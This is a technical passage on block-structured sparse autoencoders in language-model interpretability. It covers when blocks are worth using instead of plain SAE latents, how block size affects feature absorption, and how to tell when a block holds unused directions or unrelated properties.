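A block model has one more setting than an SAE, the block size, and can lose some accuracy. It is worth trying if the property of interest has several dimensions, occurs alongside other properties and is split among many SAE latents. It also helps if the position inside the block is useful, for example to identify which month a text mentions. Extra directions add nothing for properties that are simply present or absent.

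The case for using sums of low-dimensional blocks is stronger for vision than for language. Fel and colleagues suspect that plain blocks don't match the structure of language, although the SASA results suggest they can still be useful there. An easy first check is to group the latents of an existing SAE and see whether a group's combined contribution forms a clear shape that no single latent shows.

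If blocks are too small, several of them will cover different parts of the same property, and absorption may rise. A block size that works for one kind of feature can be too small for another. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced SASA's block size from six to two, average absorption rose from 23.9% to 43.4% for concept families, but only from 11.3% to 13.9% for first letters.

Blocks that are too large may leave directions unused or combine unrelated properties. Stable rank and effective rank can reveal unused directions, and it is best to check both. Unrelated properties are harder to detect because together they can use all of a block's directions. One test is whether some of a block's coordinates vary independently of the others. For example, if a four-dimensional block contains two circles that can each appear without the other, two smaller blocks would describe the data better.

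A mixed block can still be useful, however. One SASA block in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in a separate area of the block. This grouping might suit someone studying references to time, but someone studying only months would probably prefer smaller blocks.
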